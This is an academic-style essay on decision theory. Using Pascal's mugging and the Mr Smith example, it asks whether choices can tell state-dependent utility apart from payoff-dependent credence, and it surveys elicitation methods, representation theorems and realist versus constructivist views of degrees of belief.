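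But a dollar is 100 yen at the first rate and 150 yen at the third, so she is also indifferent between a ticket that pays 100 yen if the first rate holds and one that pays 150 yen if the third does. If a yen is worth the same to her in every state, she must think the first rate 1.5 times as likely as the third. Her three probabilities are then about 0.405, 0.324 and 0.270. Savage's theorem gives a unique probability function either way, but which function it gives depends on whether we treat dollars or yen as the constant outcomes.

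### Why rescaling is not enough to turn one agent into the other

State-dependent utility differs from payoff-dependent credence because rescaling utility state by state keeps one probability function for every act and doesn't change the shape of the utility function. For example, we could describe the bounded-utility agent as having a credence of one in a million, instead of one in a thousand, that the mugger will pay, if we also multiplied her utility by about 1,000 in the states where he pays. She would have the same low credence whether he promised one unit or 999, and her utility would still have a ceiling.

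The falling-credence agent differs in both respects. Baccelli explains the contrast. If utilities can be rescaled state by state, a person's choices leave her beliefs open but reveal a good deal about her desires, because in every state that matters to her choices she ranks differences in utility the same way. If probabilities and utilities may both vary with the act, her choices determine neither her beliefs nor her desires.

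In one of his examples, three states have probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, and an act pays 49, 25 and 1 in those states, respectively. Someone whose utility equals the payoff values the act at 25. Someone with square-root utility and probabilities of 12/35, 17/35 and 6/35 also values it at 25, because the expected utility is 5, the square root of 25. The second person could use a different utility function and different probabilities for the next act.

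So if we could observe how much Mr Smith values a pound in each state, that would solve Aumann's problem, but it might not let us tell our two agents apart.

### A side bet on the mugger

The obvious way to measure a credence is to offer a small bet on the event. Suppose each agent has already given up the wallet and will receive 999 units if the mugger keeps his promise, and nothing otherwise. A third party offers each agent a ticket that pays a tiny extra sum if the mugger keeps his promise.

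The bounded-utility agent's marginal utility at *x* units is 1/(1 + *x*)², so the extra sum is worth a millionth as much to her when she has 999 units as when she has none. Her credence in the promise is 1/1,000, so she will pay only about a billionth of the sum for the ticket. Someone who inferred her credence from the price alone would underestimate it by a factor of about a million.

The falling-credence agent values every unit equally, and with 999 units at stake his credence is 1 in 999,001. He pays only about a billionth of the sum for the ticket, rather than about a millionth, because the ticket raises the stakes. This slightly lowers his credence in the 999 units he already hopes for, which cancels nearly all the benefit. His expected payoff from a promise of *x* is *x*/(1,000 + 999*x*), and at 999 units it rises by only about a billionth of anything added to *x*. He pays the same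 price as she does, so an observer cannot infer either agent's credence from the price.

In *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (1988, reprinted as Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld 1999), Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler studied the effect of existing stakes and compared three ways of measuring an expert's probability. In the lottery method, the expert compares receiving a prize if the event happens with a known chance of receiving the same prize. Scoring rules pay the expert according to how accurate a stated probability proves, and promissory notes pay a fixed sum if the event happens.

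If the expert's utility is linear in money, all three methods recover her probability. If it isn't, the lottery method still works provided she has no other stake in the event. The other two also require that she have no other stake, and even then they recover her probability only in the limit as the payments shrink to zero.

This remedy removes the difference we wanted to measure, because our two agents' credences disagree only when a lot is at stake. With no other stake and a tiny payment, both have a credence of about 1/1,000 and price the ticket at about 1/1,000 of what it pays.

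### Lotteries with known odds

Suppose an urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Each agent can have 10 units for certain, or a million units if a ball drawn from the urn is red. The bounded-utility agent values the gamble at just under 0.5 and the 10 units at 10/11, or about 0.91, so she takes the 10 units. The falling-credence agent would take the gamble if he accepted the even odds of drawing red, because it would then be worth 500,000 units to him.

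He accepts the odds only if his doubts are confined to uncertain prospects like the mugger's promise. If he doubts every large payoff, he gives red a credence of about one in a million, values the gamble at just under one unit, and takes the 10, as she does. The agent who matches her in all of Savage's choices must doubt every large payoff.

One can also look for the first kind by raising the prize. In the economist Paul Healy's lecture notes *Beliefs*, a person believes an event to degree *p* if she is indifferent between receiving a sum of money if the event happens and receiving the same sum with known probability *p*. Stakes independence requires *p* to be the same for every sum. If the falling-credence agent trusts the known odds of an urn, he treats the mugger's word as equivalent to a 1 in 1,999 chance for a prize of one unit and a 1 in 999,001 chance for a prize of 999. If he doubts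 the urn as well, the equivalent chance is 1 in 1,000 for both prizes.

A falling figure would be a discovery, because the person's choices would violate P4 and no ceiling on utility would explain them. People treat known and unknown odds differently. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and one with 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red from the first urn than on red from the second, and would also rather bet on black from the first. No fixed probabilities fit these choices, since red and black from the second urn would each need a probability below one half, but the two must add up to one.

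Someone who doubts only uncertain payoffs makes Ellsberg's choices. Suppose his ordinary credence in each colour is 1/2 and the prize is one unit. For the second urn, his credence in red falls to 1/3 when he bets on red, and his credence in black falls to 1/3 when he bets on black. For the first urn, his credence stays at 1/2, so he prefers to bet on that urn whichever colour he chooses. The bounded-utility agent is indifferent between the urns.

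But we could describe the same person by his values instead. Let his credence in each colour from the second urn stay at 1/2, and let his utility be *x*/(1 + *x*) when the odds are unknown and *x* when they are known. A bet of one unit on the second urn then has an expected utility of 1/4, the same as a sure 1/3 of a unit, which is what the bet was worth to him before. The test rules out a ceiling that applies to every prospect, but not one that applies only when the odds are unknown. To read the result as a fact about belief, we have to assume that a unit is worth the same to him however he wins it.

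We can also test the bounded-utility agent's account of herself by offering her gambles with known odds. Under the utility function *x*/(1 + *x*), she would prefer any sure amount above one unit to an even chance of any prize, however large. We can make her less cautious by using *x*/(*c* + *x*) with a large *c*, but a chance *p* of any prize is still worth less than *cp*/(1 − *p*) units to her.

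If the wallet is worth one unit and she refuses every promise while giving each a 1 in 1,000 chance of being kept, *c* can be at most 999. An even chance of any prize is therefore worth less than 999 wallets to her. If she gave up 2,000 wallets for an even chance of something larger, this function and this credence could not together explain her refusal. The same test can't be run on Bostrom's Pascal. His credence was 1 in 10 quadrillion, so *c* could be nearly 10 quadrillion, and nobody can offer a lottery on that scale.

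### New evidence

Evidence for the promise raises the credence of a bounded-utility agent as well as that of an agent who refuses out of doubt. It could therefore persuade either one to accept, so acceptance after seeing evidence may not show whether the earlier refusal came from doubt or indifference.

Suppose the agents see something a million times likelier if the mugger is honest than if he is a fraud. By Bayes's rule, each multiplies the odds of honesty by a million:

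| | Bounded-utility agent | Falling-credence agent, 999 units at stake | Falling-credence agent, 999,999 units at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence before | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 999,001 | 1 in 999,000,001 |
| Credence after | 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.001 |

When asked what they now believe about a promise of 999 units, she says it will almost certainly be kept and he says the chances are about even, yet they make the same choices. Her expected utility from the promise is about 0.998, which is also her utility from 499.75 units for certain. His expected payoff is 0.50025 × 999, or 499.75 units. Each would give up 499 units for the promise but not 500. Both value the promise of 999,999 units at just under 1,000 units for certain.

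The falling-credence agent's penalty and Bayes's rule both multiply each state's probability by some factor and then rescale. Updating his own credences therefore gives the same result as updating the ordinary probabilities and then applying his penalty. This holds for any evidence and any number of states.

Other payoff-dependent credences fail this test. In one version of the representation that Dillenberger and his co-authors describe, the agent's value for an act is the square of its ordinary expected utility. If a bet has ordinary utility 1 when won and 0 when lost, the agent's credence in winning is then the square of the ordinary probability.

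Suppose the ordinary probability is 1/2, so his credence is 1/4. If he sees evidence that is three times as likely if he wins as if he loses, the ordinary probability rises to 3/4. To keep choosing as before, he would need a credence of 9/16, but Bayes's rule raises his credence from 1/4 to only 1/2. He now prefers a certain outcome with an ordinary utility of 0.72 to the bet, because 0.72 squared is 0.518, which is more than 1/2, while the agent with ordinary credences prefers the bet.

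An observer could use evidence to rule out some payoff-dependent credences, but only by assuming that the agent applies Bayes's rule directly to his payoff-dependent credences. This test would fail if the agent instead privately updated his ordinary probabilities and then recalculated his payoff-dependent credences from them.

Evidence is more useful if Pascal doubts large promises because few people are rich. Once he has seen the prize in the notary's strongbox, he has no reason to think a larger prize is less likely to be paid. If his utility has no ceiling and his credence that the mugger will bring the 100 livres is 1/1,000, he should give up as much as 1,000 units for a ticket that pays a million. The bounded-utility agent won't give up even 1/500 of a unit for it. This test would show whether he refused for evidential reasons, provided that seeing the strongbox convinces him the prize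 is there and doesn't change what he believes about the mugger.

New information can do more to separate belief from value in Mr Smith's case. Karni and Schmeidler, in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, derive probability and utility together from how a person revises her preferences among acts when she learns more about which states are likely. They place no restriction on how her preferences in one state relate to those in another. Jay Lu's 2019 method also relies on information supplied by the observer, though Tsakas warns that it may need a large dataset because it uses choices that vary at random. Neither kind of data distinguishes an agent with the hyperbolic penalty from the bounded-utility agent, because their choices change in the same way.

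### A change in values

We could change what a person wants while keeping the evidence fixed. If Ben built his prior from his values, the price he will pay for a small money bet on the mugger's promise should fall a thousandfold if he suddenly comes to love opera.

However, a drop in price would not prove that his credence had fallen. His credence might still be 1 in 1,000, with opera and money both counting towards a total that has diminishing utility. An extra pound would then matter less to him in the states where he will be at the opera every night, so the price would fall for the same reason as in the side bet. A price that stayed the same would be more informative, because it would count against a prior built from his values. It would not count against credences that vary with the act and are designed to reproduce the choices of someone with fixed credences.

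An experimenter can't quickly give Ben a taste for opera, but can randomly assign people different interests, as Mayraz did by assigning the roles of farmer and baker. Because the assignment is random, a person's role is not evidence about wheat, so any difference between the groups must come from their stakes.

A difference in reported beliefs may still not reflect a difference in actual beliefs, because an accuracy bonus is worth less to a student who has just earned a lot. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) extends this problem to research on motivated beliefs generally. People in those studies care how things turn out, so an observer may mistake a difference in how much they value money for a difference in what they believe. Such experiments need an accuracy payment that is worth the same to every group in every state.

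### Asking, with and without payment

The simplest approach is to ask the two agents what they believe. With 999 units at stake, she says 1 in 1,000 and he says about 1 in a million. These answers would separate belief from value if we trusted them, but the agents lose nothing by answering wrongly when no payment depends on what they say. Baccelli explains that economists prefer to infer beliefs from preferences partly to make sure they find the beliefs a person is ready to act on.

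A scoring rule pays a person less the further her reported probability is from what happens. Under the quadratic rule, she reports a number *r* and receives 1 − (1 − *r*)² if the event happens and 1 − *r*² if it doesn't. If her credence is *p* and her utility is linear in the payment, she maximizes her expected utility by reporting *r* = *p*.

The rule misleads when utility is not linear. Someone with a credence of 0.9 whose utility is the square root of the payment would do best to report about 0.83. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* describes a 1970 result by Winkler and Allan Murphy that, under the quadratic rule, people who dislike risk spread their reports more evenly over the possibilities, and people who seek risk make them more extreme. One remedy is to pay in chances of a fixed prize instead of in money, so that nobody has to trade a larger payment against a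 smaller one.

Existing stakes distort reported probabilities even when the payments for reporting are tiny. If the bounded-utility agent stands to gain 999 units from the mugger's honesty, she does best to report about one in a billion. So does the falling-credence agent, because choosing a report under a scoring rule is choosing an act. Paying for an answer gives us a reason to take it seriously but also turns it back into a bet, so no system of payments can distinguish two people who rank all acts alike.

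In 1999, Karni proposed a scheme for eliciting the beliefs of people whose utility depends on the state. Its estimates approach their beliefs as the payments grow without limit, so, as Tsakas points out, it needs either enormous payments or hypothetical ones. It also assumes that utility in each state is bounded, but whether Pascal's utility is bounded is part of what we are trying to find out.

### Betting on something she doesn't care about

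Tsakas avoids Mr Smith's problem by asking about a different event. In his example, a man is paralysed and his wife would value money more if he recovered, so her bets on his recovery are unreliable evidence of her beliefs. The man enters a drug trial, the *proxy*, in which he has an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo. His wife cares whether he recovers, but once that is settled, she doesn't care which one he took.

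Suppose her credence in recovery is 0.3 if he takes the drug and 0.1 if he takes the placebo. The second figure is what we want to know, since it is her credence in his recovery without the trial. Her full credences, which we cannot see, are:

| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| He recovers | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| He stays paralysed | 0.35 | 0.45 |

We offer her bets on the drug that are cancelled unless he recovers. Within those states a pound has one value to her, so her bets reveal her credence that he took the drug, given recovery, which is 3/4. Bets that are cancelled unless he stays paralysed give 7/16. If *R* is her overall credence in recovery and she accepts the announced odds of the trial, then

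(3/4)*R* + (7/16)(1 − *R*) = 1/2,

so *R* is 1/5. Her credence in recovery given the placebo is therefore (1/4 × 1/5) ÷ 1/2, or 1/10.

Tsakas compares this with instrumental variables in statistics, where a researcher replaces an implausible assumption with one she can defend more easily. It is easier to defend the assumption that a wife doesn't care which pill her husband took, given his health, than the assumption that she doesn't care about his health. The assumption about the pill could still fail if the drug had side effects. The trial also has to be relevant, because if the drug made no difference to recovery, both conditional credences would be 1/2 and the equation would hold for every *R*.

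Trials are not always available, so Tsakas suggests other proxies in the 2022 version of the paper. For instance, we might tell the wife that a doctor has predicted recovery, but that there is an even chance he is a charlatan whose predictions are unrelated to the outcome.

Suppose the wife is a falling-credence agent to whom recovery is worth three units. She divides the two credences in the top row by 4, then rescales all four so they sum to 1. Both credences in a row change by the same factor, so her conditional credences are still 3/4 and 7/16 and she accepts the same bets. The calculation therefore again gives 1/10 as her credence in recovery on the placebo, but her actual credence is about 0.027.

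The mistake arises because the wife doesn't accept the announced odds of one half. She thinks recovery less likely, and recovery would suggest that her husband had received the drug, so she gives him only a 46 per cent chance of being in the treatment group. Tsakas's method assumes that a person accepts the odds of a random draw even when she has a stake in its consequences. That is reasonable for most people, and a wife who was told "one half" and answered "46 per cent" would reveal something that her bets conceal.

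### Choices under imagined probabilities

The remaining approach is not limited to bets a person could actually place. In *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983) also ask what she would prefer if the states had certain given probabilities.

We would ask Mr Smith to compare lotteries over combined outcomes such as "£50 and my wife has lived". One lottery gives an even chance of "£50 and she has lived" or "nothing and she has died". The other gives an even chance of "nothing and she has lived" or "£100 and she has died". Both lotteries set the chance of her death at one half, so his own opinion of the operation is irrelevant. If he is indifferent between them, £100 after her death is worth as much to him as £50 if she lives.

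We know from his real bets that £100 paid if she lives is worth twice as much to him as £100 paid if she dies. That difference comes entirely from how much he values money in each case, so he must think the operation has an even chance of success. Baccelli presents a theorem by Karni and Schmeidler that works this way, and shows that it recovers the beliefs of a husband who would become cautious, ascetic or merely downhearted if she died. If money would mean nothing to him after her death, the theorem can't determine his probability, but it can show that this is because of his values rather than his beliefs.

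The theorem requires the imagined preferences and the real ones to agree within each state. If Mr Smith prefers one gamble to another on the supposition that his wife has lived, his real preference given that she has lived must be the same. A later note on the theorem, *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences*, keeps this condition. In *On the determination of subjective probability by choices*, Edi Karni and Philippe Mongin criticise the 1983 system because it depends on an arbitrary choice of imagined probabilities and so doesn't guarantee a unique answer. They prefer the Karni and Schmeidler system, and argue that its probabilities correctly represent a person's beliefs even when they differ from those inferred from her bets in the usual way.

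We can ask both agents to suppose that the mugger will pay a million units with a probability of exactly one half, and to compare this with 10 units for certain. The bounded-utility agent still prefers the 10. The falling-credence agent could doubt the stated odds of a draw from a real urn, but he can't doubt a stipulated probability while still supposing it. If he values every unit equally, he has to prefer the gamble.

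So the two descriptions lead to different answers here, even for the agent whose real choices match hers. His imagined preferences also disagree with his real ones, because he refuses the same gamble on an urn. That violates the agreement condition, so we can't use Karni and Schmeidler's theorem to assign him a probability. An observer who believed his answers would still learn that he refuses real gambles out of doubt.

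Baccelli takes seriously the complaint that preferences between lotteries that stipulate different probabilities for the same event have no clear meaning in terms of behaviour. When Mr Smith compares two lotteries that stipulate the same chance of his wife's death, we can take his answer as what he would choose if he held that belief. But if one lottery stipulates a 10 per cent chance and the other 90, he has to compare acting on one belief with acting on another, and nobody ever faces that choice. Schervish and his co-authors need a similar hypothetical act for their own solution, in which an auxiliary experiment determines both the prize and the state of nature.

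Baccelli argues that any complete solution to Mr Smith's problem must use preferences that go beyond choices. The problem is harder for the falling-credence agent, because Mr Smith's imagined answers can be checked against his real preferences within each state, while the falling-credence agent's answers are informative only because they fail that check.

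## Whether there is a fact about which description is right

Suppose a man and a woman both refuse every promise a mugger makes, and would make the same choices as each other in every other situation. The man says he keeps his wallet because the mugger is surely lying. The woman says the mugger may well be honest, but it hardly matters. They seem to give different reasons, but no choice either of them makes could show who holds which reason.

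Suppose she is the bounded-utility agent with the utility function *x*/(1 + *x*), and gives the mugger an even chance of being honest. A promise of 999 units then has an expected utility of 0.4995. Her wallet is worth one unit, which has a utility of 0.5, so she keeps it. The man is the falling-credence agent who matches her in Savage's theory. He values 999 units at 999, but with that much at stake his credence in the mugger's honesty is 1 in 1,001. The promise is therefore worth slightly less than one unit to him, so he also keeps his wallet.

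### Fitting the choices or matching the process

Behaviourists think there is nothing more to find out about these two people. In *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, Elliott describes a more general position that he calls *constructivism*. Constructivists treat preferences as basic and probabilities as numbers that a theorist constructs to represent them. They see no meaningful difference between two sets of numbers that represent the same preferences. Behaviourists add that a preference is only a disposition to choose, so for them "he is surely lying" and "it hardly matters" describe the same pattern of refusals.

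In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Easwaran says that Savage and Jeffrey both treat preferences as more basic than probabilities and utilities, and he calls this the orthodox view. He explores the opposite order, in which probabilities and utilities come first and determine what to prefer.

Realists hold that credences are states of mind that exist independently of preferences and help to cause them. If they are right, a set of numbers can reproduce all of a person's choices and still misdescribe her. Suppose two shopkeepers each take 10 per cent off a price and add 20 per cent tax, but one applies the discount first and the other applies the tax first. A price of £100 becomes £108 in both shops, so customers can't tell from their bills which method was used, but each shopkeeper did use one of them.

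In his 2010 textbook *Prospect Theory*, Wakker calls a model paramorphic if it gets people's choices right without matching the process behind them, and homeomorphic if it matches the process too. Both descriptions of the man get his choices right. Realists want to know which one is homeomorphic, and behaviourists deny that this is a further question about what he believes.

Karni distinguishes using choices to *define* a person's beliefs from using them to *measure* beliefs the person already has. Only a measurement can give the wrong answer, as it did with Mr Smith's bets. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, complains that decision theorists have rarely distinguished the problem of measuring belief from that of justifying claims about what rational belief is like. Ramsey, who proved an early representation theorem in 1926, declined to work out all the details because he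 thought it would be like calculating seven decimal places of a result valid only to two. This worry about precision makes sense for a measurement but would be strange for a definition.

Behaviourists can still say a lot about what the man and the woman believe. If the prize is the same and nothing else is at stake, both would rather bet on the mugger's honesty than on ten heads in a row. So both consider his honesty more likely, in Savage's sense. The behaviourist rejects only the man's extra claim that the mugger becomes less trustworthy as the promise grows, because the man would make the same choices if it were false.

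A behaviourist might also count speech as behaviour. The two people say different things, so the descriptions would no longer fit all the evidence equally well. But we treat "he is surely lying" as a sign of low credence because we assume that low credence usually makes people say it, and that assumption is much closer to realism.

### Degrees of belief that are not probabilities

In 2000 the philosopher Lyle Zynda showed that a person's choices don't even determine whether her degrees of belief are probabilities. If someone maximises expected utility with a probability function *p*, we can replace each probability with 9*p* + 1. The new numbers range from 1 for an impossible event to 10 for a certain one. If two events can't both happen, the number for "one or the other" is the sum of their numbers minus 1, whereas for probabilities it would be just the sum.

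These numbers reproduce her choices if we also change the rule that combines them with utility. For each outcome, the new rule multiplies the utility by the new number and subtracts the utility. That leaves 9*p* times the utility, so every option scores nine times its expected utility and the ranking stays the same.

Elliott adds a version in which the numbers don't even lie on a straight line when plotted against the probabilities. He replaces *p* with 10 to the power *p*. Instead of multiplying and adding, his rule raises each of these numbers to the power of the outcome's utility and multiplies the results. An option with expected utility *v* then scores 10 to the power *v*, which also preserves the ranking. All three versions describe the woman's refusal equally well:

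| Measure of belief | Her degree of belief that the mugger is honest | Score for the promise | Score for the wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | 0.5 | 0.4995 | 0.5 |
| 9*p* + 1 | 5.5 | 4.4955 | 4.5 |
| 10*ᵖ* | 3.1623 | 3.1586 | 3.1623 |

Zynda's example creates a problem for a well-known argument that rational people must have probabilistic degrees of belief. The argument's premise is that a rational person's preferences satisfy axioms such as Savage's. Savage's theorem lets us represent anyone with such preferences as maximising expected utility with a probability function, and the argument concludes that a rational person's degrees of belief are probabilities. But we can represent the same person equally well with degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, so the conclusion doesn't follow. The uniqueness part of Savage's theorem doesn't rule out this second representation, because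 it applies only once we have chosen expected utility as the rule for combining degrees of belief with utilities.

A constructivist can close the gap by saying that having probabilistic degrees of belief just means being representable as having them. This saves the conclusion but weakens it, since the same person then has degrees of belief of 9*p* + 1 in exactly the same sense. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, note that philosophers often use these theorems both to say what degrees of belief are and to justify the rule that they should be probabilities. They argue that the theorems cannot be used for either purpose. Zynda thought a realist about numerical degrees of belief could still use the theorems, but only by adding some other consideration, such as simplicity, that singles out the probabilities as the true description.

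### Simplicity, surprise and primitive credence

Expected utility is certainly simpler than Zynda's rule, which adds 1 to everything and then subtracts it. It is less clearly simpler than Elliott's rule, and it is hard to see why the rule with the simpler arithmetic should be the one that matches a person's mind. Still, scientists prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the same data, and a realist can do the same.

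This is a reason to describe the man with the wallet as we describe the woman, because a single credence of one half then covers all his choices, instead of a different credence for every stake. But if he ranks propositions in Jeffrey's way, either description needs only one set of credences, so hers is no longer simpler. And if we choose her description for him, we have to tell him that he is mistaken about his own reason.

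A second reply to Zynda is that beliefs do more than help to produce choices. They also respond to evidence and leave people surprised when things turn out differently from what they expected. Since the man and the woman make all the same choices, a realist has to look for a difference in something they don't choose. Suppose a friend has paid the mugger on behalf of each of them, so that each will get 999 units if he is honest. If the units arrive, she should be no more surprised than by a coin landing heads, while he should be about as surprised as by ten heads in a row. (Disappointment would be a poor test. If nothing arrives, he won't be disappointed because he never expected it, and she won't because she hardly cared.)

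If he were amazed and she were not, a realist could reasonably conclude that he had doubted the mugger and she hadn't. But once he has refused on his own account, he has no stake left and his credence returns to one half. Someone who had an ordinary reason to think the mugger a liar would still think so after walking away. "He is surely lying" therefore describes how the man evaluates the option of paying, not a settled opinion about the mugger. A realist might decide that his real credence was one half all along, and that the smaller figure reflects caution that he mistakes for doubt.

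Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek gave a more radical reply in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007). They argued that we should treat credence as a primitive concept, understood through its connections with concepts such as evidence and chance, rather than define it in terms of bets or preferences. Their counterexample to such definitions is a Zen monk who, like Joyce's Buddhist, has credences but no preferences.

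A primitivist about credence can say that the man doubts the mugger and the woman doesn't, even though they make the same choices. This preserves a fact about which description is right but makes it harder to discover. If the two also spoke alike and showed the same surprise, a primitivist could still insist that their credences differed, but she would have nothing to support the claim. Primitivism alone also doesn't rule out Zynda's numbers, because a primitive quantity may have more than one correct scale.

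Hájek returned to the example in 2008 with what he called a flat-footed reply. He said that the standard axioms define the thesis that credences should be probabilities, and 9*p* + 1 violates those axioms. Elliott thinks this misses the point because it is functions that obey or violate the axioms, and a credence isn't a function. The thesis therefore has to mean that a probability function can accurately represent rational credences. Another function may also represent them accurately, unless there is only one correct way to assign numbers to a state of mind.

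### When two descriptions say the same thing

Elliott compares credence with length. On the usual scale, if we cut a rod in two, the length of the whole is the sum of the lengths of the parts. If we instead gave a rod of *m* metres the number 10 to the power *m*, the number for the whole would be the product of the numbers for the parts. The rod would be no different, but we would have to rewrite our physical laws. Hooke's law, for example, gives the force needed to stretch a spring as its stiffness times the length of the stretch. With the new numbers, the old formula would give a force even for an unstretched spring, because a stretch of 0 metres now has the number 1. To fix the formula, we would rewrite force in the same way and raise the new length to the power of the stiffness.

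In Elliott's view, we do the same thing when we replace *p* with 10*ᵖ* and multiplication-and-addition with powers and products. He calls his position *structural realism*, and compares it with stricter kinds of realism and with constructivism:

| Position | Descriptions equivalent to ordinary probabilities |
|---|---|
| Numerical realism | none |
| Scalar realism | 10*p* |
| Structural realism | 10*p*, 9*p* + 1 and 10*ᵖ* |
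| Constructivism | all of these, as well as altered credences with a matching attitude to risk or state-dependent utility |

The last row includes cases in which one change in the person cancels another. Suppose we square every probability, so that one half becomes a quarter, and add an attitude to risk such that she uses the square root of each credence when she chooses. Her choices stay the same. Elliott says that on the usual reading this describes a different person, because she now has an attitude to risk that affects her choices. If we instead treat the credence and the attitude to risk as two parts of what *p* measured, together they describe the same person in more detail, but the quarter alone is not her credence in the old sense.

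Elliott requires a one-to-one match between the two theories if they are to differ only in notation and not in psychology. Fixed formulas must relate each credence and utility in one theory to its counterpart in the other. Corresponding pairs of credences and utilities must produce the same preferences. The match must also preserve the independence of belief and desire, so that any admissible credences can be combined with any admissible utilities.

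We can apply Elliott's test to the man who says the mugger is surely lying, though Elliott doesn't discuss credences that vary with the prize. The man's credence is 1/3 when one unit is at stake and 1/1,001 when 999 units are, while the woman's is one half both times. No fixed formula turns her number into both of his. His credences also depend on his utilities, so we can't combine them freely with other utilities. If the varying figures are what he believes, he and the woman have different psychologies, even though they make the same choices.

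But suppose we say that he believes the mugger has an even chance, and that the varying figures are only a step in his calculation. His credences are then the same as hers, and a fixed formula connects their utilities, since his utility for *x* units is *x* and hers is *x*/(1 + *x*). If we consider only utility functions that stay between 0 and 1 on her scale, the two theories now pass Elliott's test, and his theory is hers in another notation. So we can't tell from the test alone whether he doubts the mugger. We first have to know which number represents his degree of belief, and to establish that, the realist needs something like his surprise when the 999 units arrive.

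### Caring about possible worlds

Some writers accept that there is a fact behind the numbers but deny that it is purely a fact about belief. In the LessWrong post *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Wei Dai considers several meanings for the weights that a prior gives to possible worlds. They may be beliefs about which world is real or which world one is in, or they may measure how real each world is. Wei Dai leans towards a fourth reading, in which all possible worlds are real and the weights measure how much one cares about each of them.

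His reason is that every prior is arbitrary. Before seeing anything, a person should be in total ignorance, yet any set of weights contains some information. Solomonoff induction, for example, depends on which universal computer we use to measure the length of programs, and we have no basis for choosing one over another. Arbitrariness looks like a fault in a belief about the world but is easier to accept in values, since people are allowed to care about what they like.

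Vladimir Nesov's post *Representing Preference by Probability Measures* gives mathematical support for this view. Like the Bolker–Jeffrey transformation, it shows that different combinations of probability and utility can express the same preferences. If preference is all there is, neither probability nor utility has a better claim to be objective.

Philosophers of physics have considered something similar for the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible result of a measurement happens in some branch of the universe. Greaves (2004), in *Understanding Deutsch's probability in a deterministic multiverse*, argues that supporters of the interpretation can have everything they need from probability without ignorance or uncertainty, given a suitable principle of rationality. Quantum mechanics supplies a weight for each branch, but no physical theory supplies weights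 for all the worlds Wei Dai has in mind.

A reader of the post asked why anyone should then care about worlds that obey simple laws, rather than worlds where everything turns out the way they want. One reply was that people don't in fact care only about convenient worlds. If someone proved to you that all possible worlds are real, you probably wouldn't put all your money into lottery tickets. But this only describes how people happen to distribute their concern among worlds, and doesn't give them a reason to keep it that way.

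Evidence is the harder problem. Suppose a woman cares equally about worlds in which an urn holds nine black balls and one red, and worlds in which it holds one black and nine red. Within each kind of world, she divides her concern according to how many balls there are of each colour:

| | She draws black | She draws red |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly black urn | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Mostly red urn | 0.05 | 0.45 |

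If she draws a black ball, what she does next affects only the worlds in the left-hand column. She cares about the mostly black urn nine times as much there, so she acts as Bayes's rule would have her act, without having to stop caring about anything.

Suppose another woman gives each of the four boxes a weight of 0.25. After she draws a black ball, both urns still matter equally to her, and however many balls she draws, she could spread her concern so that she never learned anything. If the weights are beliefs, her mistake is ignoring that draws from a mostly black urn are usually black, but if they measure how much she cares, she has unusual tastes and isn't wrong about the urn. In the forum discussion *what does probability really mean*, someone also uses an urn to defend the older view: being told how many balls of each colour it holds changes your probabilities, although the urn stays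 the same. On that view, evidence should obviously matter because probabilities were about the urn from the start. Someone who thinks probabilities measure concern has to add that concern ought to follow the proportions of the balls, which is hard to defend without saying that those proportions make black more likely.

Payoff-dependent credences look less strange on Wei Dai's view, because it isn't irrational to care less about worlds in which one is already enormously lucky. But when the man with the wallet says "he is surely lying", he would then mean that he cares little about worlds where the mugger hands him 999 units. That is close to what the woman meant when she said it hardly matters. The man would probably reject this reading, because he meant to make a claim about the mugger.

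## What changes with the description

Two people who make all the same choices may still need to defend them differently. When the man with the wallet says the mugger is surely lying, muggers can prove him wrong by keeping their promises. Suppose friends pay a thousand muggers on behalf of him and the woman who says it hardly matters. Each mugger promises 999 units, and 500 of them keep their word. With that much at stake, he gave each promise a credence of 1 in 1,001, while she gave it one half. If a kept promise counts as 1 and a broken one as 0, the average squared difference between forecast and result is 0.499 for him and 0.25 for her.

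Her own defence is about value, so to change her mind we would have to persuade her that 999 units are much better than 99.

### Reasons to believe and reasons to act

Philosophers distinguish epistemic reasons for a belief, which bear on whether it is true, from practical reasons, which concern the benefits of holding it. If a millionaire offers £1,000 to anyone who believes that the number of stars is even, people have a practical reason to believe it but no epistemic reason, because the offer is not evidence of how many stars there are.

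"It would have bad consequences if true" is usually considered the wrong kind of reason for giving a claim a low credence. If the mugger is honest, Pascal loses a fortune by refusing him, and if a vast reward is possible, Pascal may have to reorganise his life around it. Neither consequence is evidence that the mugger is a fraud, though both give Pascal reason to wish he were.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, made a similar complaint about the minimax rule, under which a statistician chooses the option whose greatest risk is smallest. Abraham Wald had shown that someone who follows this rule acts as if Nature were picking the probabilities to hurt him. But people value different things, so each of them would have to assume that this is the worst of all possible worlds for him. Such rules, Jeffrey wrote, "presuppose a great sensitivity on the part of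 Nature to human likes and dislikes". The man who thought rain in Ghana would fall wherever it paid him least makes the same assumption.

Wald knew that Nature has no such wishes, but thought it perhaps not unreasonable to *behave* as if it did. Jeffrey agreed that extreme caution is sometimes wise, though he said we lack an account of when. That concession supports choosing cautiously, but not believing that Nature is hostile.

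Jeffrey treated Pascal's Wager in the same way. He argued that this kind of faith is a commitment to a line of action, not intellectual assent to a thesis. He compared it with Socrates' defence of inquiry in Plato's *Meno*. If finding knowledge gains 1,000 units and a fruitless search loses one, inquiry is worthwhile even when the chance of success is only 0.001. The value of knowledge gives Socrates a reason to search for it but does not raise the probability that the search will succeed.

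### Can the stakes affect what we should believe?

Some epistemologists hold that whether a person knows something, or may believe it outright, depends partly on how bad it would be for her to be wrong. This view is called *pragmatic encroachment*. Suppose a woman remembers that a pharmacy opens on Sundays. Her memory may be enough for her to know that it will be open if she wants toothpaste, but not if her child needs insulin, in which case she should telephone first.

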